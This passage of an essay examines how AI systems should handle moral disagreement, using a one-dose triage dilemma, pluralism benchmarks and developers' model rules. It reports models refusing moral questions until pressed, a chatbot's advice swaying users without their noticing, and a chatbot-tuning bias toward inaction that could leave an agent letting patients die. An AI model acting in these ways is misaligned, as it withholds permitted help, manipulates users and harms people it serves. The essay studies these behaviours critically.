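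Defenders of voting can reply that people have often established rights by voting for them. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority to change a basic right, and courts enforce such rights against later majorities. A developer could similarly fix certain rights first and combine opinions only on the questions those rights leave open. The voting system for driverless cars could accommodate this, since Noothigattu and colleagues suggested adding ethical principles over time and using the vote only in cases the principles did not settle.

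Someone would still have to decide how far the right extends. If it covers only people whose deaths would be a means of saving others, it protects the man on the bridge but not the person on the side track in Switch. A majority in each of the three countries would accept that limit, but the person on the side track has as much to lose as the man on the bridge. Giving everyone at risk a veto would protect both of them, but the other five would die in each case.

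## What should a deployed system do when people disagree?

Whatever standard a developer chooses, many users will reject some of the resulting answers. A system could avoid taking sides by describing the disagreement and leaving the decision to someone else. That works well for some requests, but not when the system itself has to act.

### One dose, four tasks

In the earlier example, a doctor has one dose of a drug left, enough to cure either one severely ill patient or five others at an early stage of the same disease. How an AI system should handle this dilemma depends on whether its task is to report opinion, give a verdict, apply someone else's standard or act.

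A medical student might ask what people think the doctor should do. This is a question about opinion, so the system should tell her how opinion divides, in which countries, and how good the surveys are. It has to distinguish what people think or do from what is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) suggests that models can make this distinction. The study gave six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The models' answers were nearly always yes when the question was whether reporting the culprit is right. They were yes much less often when the question was whether people do report, especially if the culprit was a friend or relative. When the question was what the models themselves would do, their answers mostly matched those about what is right.

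The paper treats this gap as an inconsistency, but a model needs it to report opinions it does not share. The predictions may still be wrong. The only human check came from four annotators, who judged whether a crime should be reported, not whether people would report it.

The student might ask instead what the system itself would do. The system could decline to answer, but users may be able to get past a refusal. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes refused on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences, so the researchers used a standard follow-up prompt to get a choice. If a system refuses at first but answers when pressed, only persistent users get its view. It would be more honest to give a tentative view and the best reason against it. For example, the system could favor treating the five because more people recover, while noting that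 the sickest patient may have the strongest claim.

In the third situation, a hospital has a rule that the sickest patient comes first, and the doctor asks the system to apply it. The dose goes to the one patient, even if the system would have favoured the five. The system can point out the consequences for the five, and it should refuse if the rule violates the universal minimum, for example by ranking patients by ethnicity. But quietly substituting its own verdict would take the decision away from the people responsible for it. The same applies when a user asks what her religion's teaching implies.

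Finally, an AI agent might control the drip that delivers the drug, with no doctor available. It would have to choose which of the six patients receive the drug, because summarizing the disagreement would not help any of them.

The same system could therefore report that people disagree, say that it would treat the five, and give the dose to the one patient under the hospital's rule, all without contradicting itself.

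### Presenting every reasonable answer

The best-known proposal for handling disagreement is Overton pluralism, in which a system gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a list or in one combined response. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, named it after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

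For the last dose, the reasonable answers probably include treating the five, treating the sickest patient and drawing lots, but probably not selling it to the highest bidder. Sorensen and colleagues argue that seeing several views encourages people to deliberate instead of judging on impulse. They also warn of false balance, in which a fringe view seems as well supported as a common one, and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

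The definition doesn't specify how large a swath must be, or of which population. Suppose a developer counts an answer as reasonable if at least 25% of a country's people accept it. In Ahlenius and Tännsjö's survey, 19% of Americans and 48% of Chinese respondents would not act in Switch, while 39% of Americans and 22% of Chinese respondents would push the man in Footbridge. In the United States, the system would then present both sides of Footbridge but only one side of Switch, and in China it would do the reverse. A 15% threshold would admit every answer in both countries, but it would also admit ranking patients by ethnicity wherever 15% of people favoured that. Sorensen and colleagues therefore allow developers to impose further restrictions, such as safety rules. Overton pluralism thus needs some minimum standard that does not depend on public opinion.

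### How much of the range models cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a score. They recruited 1,208 people matched to the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each of them three of 60 questions on politics, religion, family and similar subjects. Participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well it was represented in answers from eight models, and voted on other participants' statements. The team then grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4, and its score is

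coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found.

A question about gun control, for example, produced six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, the demand for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 2/6 = 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its share of participants, which would give this answer 0.66.

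The models averaged 0.39 on the first score, so on average they left out most viewpoints. Pooling all eight models' answers raised coverage only to 0.69. On the weighted score, the individual models averaged 0.48, and only DeepSeek V3 did better than a hypothetical answer that satisfied just the largest group (0.52).

These figures probably exaggerate how much the models omitted, because people can feel poorly represented by an answer that mentions their view. People who shared a view also did not always agree about whether an answer represented it. The number of viewpoints is uncertain too, because each question had only about 60 participants (1,208 × 3/60), and a view held by 5% of them belonged to about three people.

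A neutral answer need not be pluralistic, since a bland compromise may represent nobody at either end. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted in an earlier study, with a correlation of −0.41. But with only seven models, a correlation that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time, so although the distinction is sound, these data hardly support it.

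Models also cover fewer opinions when the prompt includes the user's own belief. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found this in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* by extracting the separate opinions in about 1,200 Reddit threads and checking how many appeared in models' answers. The models also became worse at judging which opinions were popular. In one test, GPT-4.1 identified the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time after a neutral question and 71.2% after a user had stated a belief. A doctor who mentions that she is inclined to treat the five may therefore hear fewer of the reasons for treating the one.

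Reddit users do not represent the population of any country, and the automated judge that matched opinions to answers agreed with human raters only 80% of the time. A reviewer also objected that the paper counted the views covered across several answers, whereas a user normally sees one.

Little is known about how well models cover the range of opinion outside the United States. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works published by mid-October 2026 and found none that met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism separately by country or social group. An answer that represents most Americans' views on triage could leave out the views of most people in Vietnam.

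### How a chatbot's advice changes judgments

A one-sided answer would matter less if people ignored it. Sorensen and colleagues cite an experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) that tested whether people do. They repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans before asking them to judge Switch or Footbridge.

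In both cases, people's judgments shifted toward the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet about 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. Labelling advice as machine-made is therefore a weak safeguard, because people who don't notice an influence are unlikely to correct for it. The more recent experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett, described earlier, are consistent with this, since people changed their minds about as much after AI advice as after human advice.

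Krügel's team tested only one-sided advice from an early version of ChatGPT, so we don't know from this whether presenting both sides would have had less effect. The experiment is still a good reason for a system to give its verdict only when a user asks, and to include the main objection.

### Doing nothing is also a choice

Wu and Bodhwani accept that reducing many preferences to one can be useful when a system has to choose an action. An agent that waits for a human is still making a choice, because the delay affects the patients.

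Suppose the drip is already set to give the dose to the severely ill patient, and the agent asks the doctor whether to redirect it. If she would choose to treat the five and has an 80% chance of replying in time, waiting saves 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 people on average, compared with 5 if the agent redirects the drug at once. But if she would have chosen the one patient, redirecting it at once would overrule her on a matter of life and death. Waiting is often justified even though it saves fewer people on average in the first case, but the five bear the risk of a late reply only because the drip was already set to treat the one.

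A hospital can decide in advance what the agent should do if nobody replies. The default would then be a decision people had made and could defend, rather than a result of how someone set up the equipment.

Without such an instruction, an agent may favour leaving things as they are. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), whose research on bias towards inaction and the answer "no" was mentioned earlier, compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to Dolan's account, 285 people from a representative American sample and the four models judged 13 moral dilemmas in the first study, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models endorsed inaction more often than the people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules cannot explain the whole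 preference.

A second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas without changing what was at stake. The models' answers shifted towards whichever option a "no" meant, while people's stayed fairly stable. A third study found both biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate.

The last study looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version Meta had tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without this tuning did not, and neither did one tuned on data from psychology experiments. This is fairly good evidence that the biases came from chatbot training rather than from the text the model first learned from, although it covers only one family of models. Raters may prefer the cautious answer in each case without noticing that these choices add up to a policy of doing nothing.

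The bias towards inaction is probably more dangerous in an agent than the bias towards "no", because an agent can do harm by failing to act even when nobody has asked it a question. The bias towards "no" also varies more from model to model. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheung and colleagues reported that GPT-4o did not have it. Huang also found that biases differed among newer models, as described earlier. A developer can check for both biases by asking whether the doctor should redirect the drip, then whether she should leave it alone, and by repeating both questions with the drip already set to treat the five. If neither bias affects its answers, the system will favour the same patients all four times.

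Nobody has shown how much these biases affect users' decisions. Maier told Dolan that the team had studied only the advice, not people's reactions to it.

### What developers tell their models

The table compares Anthropic's published rules for its models (January 2026), OpenAI's published rules for its models (late 2025), and China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which have regulated companies that offer these services to the public since August 2023.

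| | Anthropic | OpenAI | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | Bans on a few acts, such as helping to make weapons of mass killing | "Root" rules, which no company or user can override | Legal duties for every provider serving the public in mainland China |
| What may vary | Many defaults, by deploying company or user | Many defaults, by company, user or country | Whatever the law does not cover |
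| Contested moral questions | Balanced information, and generally no unprompted opinions | Thoughtful answers that promote no agenda | Answers must uphold "core socialist values" |

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies mainly on the model's judgment. In a summary, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says its central aim is for the model to be a good, wise and virtuous agent that can handle real decisions, including under moral uncertainty. More specific guidelines, such as those on medical advice, must never conflict with the constitution. The constitution has no separate moral rules for particular countries, although Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document.

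The few absolute bans restrict what the model itself may do rather than setting goals for it to pursue by any means. Claude must never help with a biological attack, even to stop five others, but it does not have to do whatever would prevent an attack. For these few acts, Anthropic has sided with people who refuse to push the man in Footbridge. Refusing always satisfies the bans, though Anthropic warns that refusing has downsides. None of the bans covers the last dose, so the constitution leaves that decision to the model's judgment and the hospital's instructions.

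OpenAI puts more weight on who gives the instructions. Its *Model Release Notes* list the order of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline, where "developer" means a company building on the model. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI prefers this chain of command to having models decide what is good for society. On culturally sensitive questions, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers that do not push an agenda.

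OpenAI also has the clearest policy on differences between countries. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), localization in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, may change only guideline-level defaults, unless a local law requires more. The company also promised to be more open when it significantly adapts a model to local law. So a national majority's opinion about Footbridge couldn't override a higher-level rule, but a statute on triage could. That fits the argument from self-government, at least in democracies.

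OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values: following what people intend, being honest and open, supporting human agency, showing care, and "harm minimization". The announcement, in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions new guidance on personalization and oversight but not localization. It also doesn't explain how to weigh harm to one person against harm to five, which "harm minimization" would have to settle in a sacrificial dilemma.

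In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for agents: they should stay within the scope the user has agreed to, and they should prefer reversible actions and cause as little disruption as possible. These rules are sensible for booking travel or editing files. With the drip, however, both outcomes are irreversible, and the least disruptive course is to let the dose go where it is already going. An agent that followed the second principle literally would let the five die, for much the same reason as a model with a bias towards inaction. The October 2026 revision changed the guidance on side effects, but it may have been written for simpler cases.

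China's measures require providers to prevent discrimination on grounds including ethnicity, sex, age and health. This would rule out some triage preferences that the public might support, such as favouring the young. The ban on health discrimination is harder to apply, because triage ranks patients by medical condition. The measures also exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they may not cover a hospital's internal system.

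A critic in Lawfare, an American legal publication, calls Anthropic's constitution "aggressively" Western because it treats the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. The objection is fair when the question is whether a family may decide for a patient. It is weaker in the case of the last dose, because all six patients are individuals with a claim to treatment, and respect for autonomy does not determine who gets it.

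The companies have asked the public for advice. In pilot studies for OpenAI, about 1,000 people reviewed models' behaviour and proposed rules. The company changed parts of the Spec in September 2025 after a further exercise that it calls collective alignment. Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles in 2023 and trained an experimental model on the result. These exercises can reveal rules that many people dislike, but they give the public no control over the rules because the companies choose the participants and the questions and decide which suggestions to adopt.

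Publishing rules also does not guarantee that models will follow them. In OpenAI's own tests, its later GPT-5 models complied with the Spec at rates in the mid-to-high 80 per cent range. The tests covered only text conversations, not agents, whose lapses are most likely to hurt someone.

### What the law requires

Legal texts say more about who should decide than about what to decide. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It says that people should not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and that a human should make the final decision where the effects are irreversible. It is unclear whether a hospital complies if its staff write a rule in advance and an AI agent applies it unsupervised at night.

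The European Union has binding rules on human oversight of automated decisions. Its data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. Its AI Act classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk and requires that human overseers be able to override or stop them. Neither law specifies which patient the overseer should choose. The AI Act requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them.

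In 2021, Germany wrote part of its ethics commission's advice on driverless cars into law. A car's accident-avoidance system must put human life first, and when it cannot avoid endangering someone, it must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The law does not specify whether the car may swerve into one person to spare five.

Germany also had a triage law. From 2022, hospitals that ran short of intensive care in an epidemic had to allocate it by patients' current, short-term chances of survival, and could not take it from one patient to give it to another with better chances. Applied to drugs, the first rule would not have settled whether to treat one patient or five others if all six would recover with treatment. The second would have prohibited taking the drug from the one patient if her treatment had already begun. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2025, mainly because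 the federal parliament had no power to pass it, and did not decide which patients should come first.
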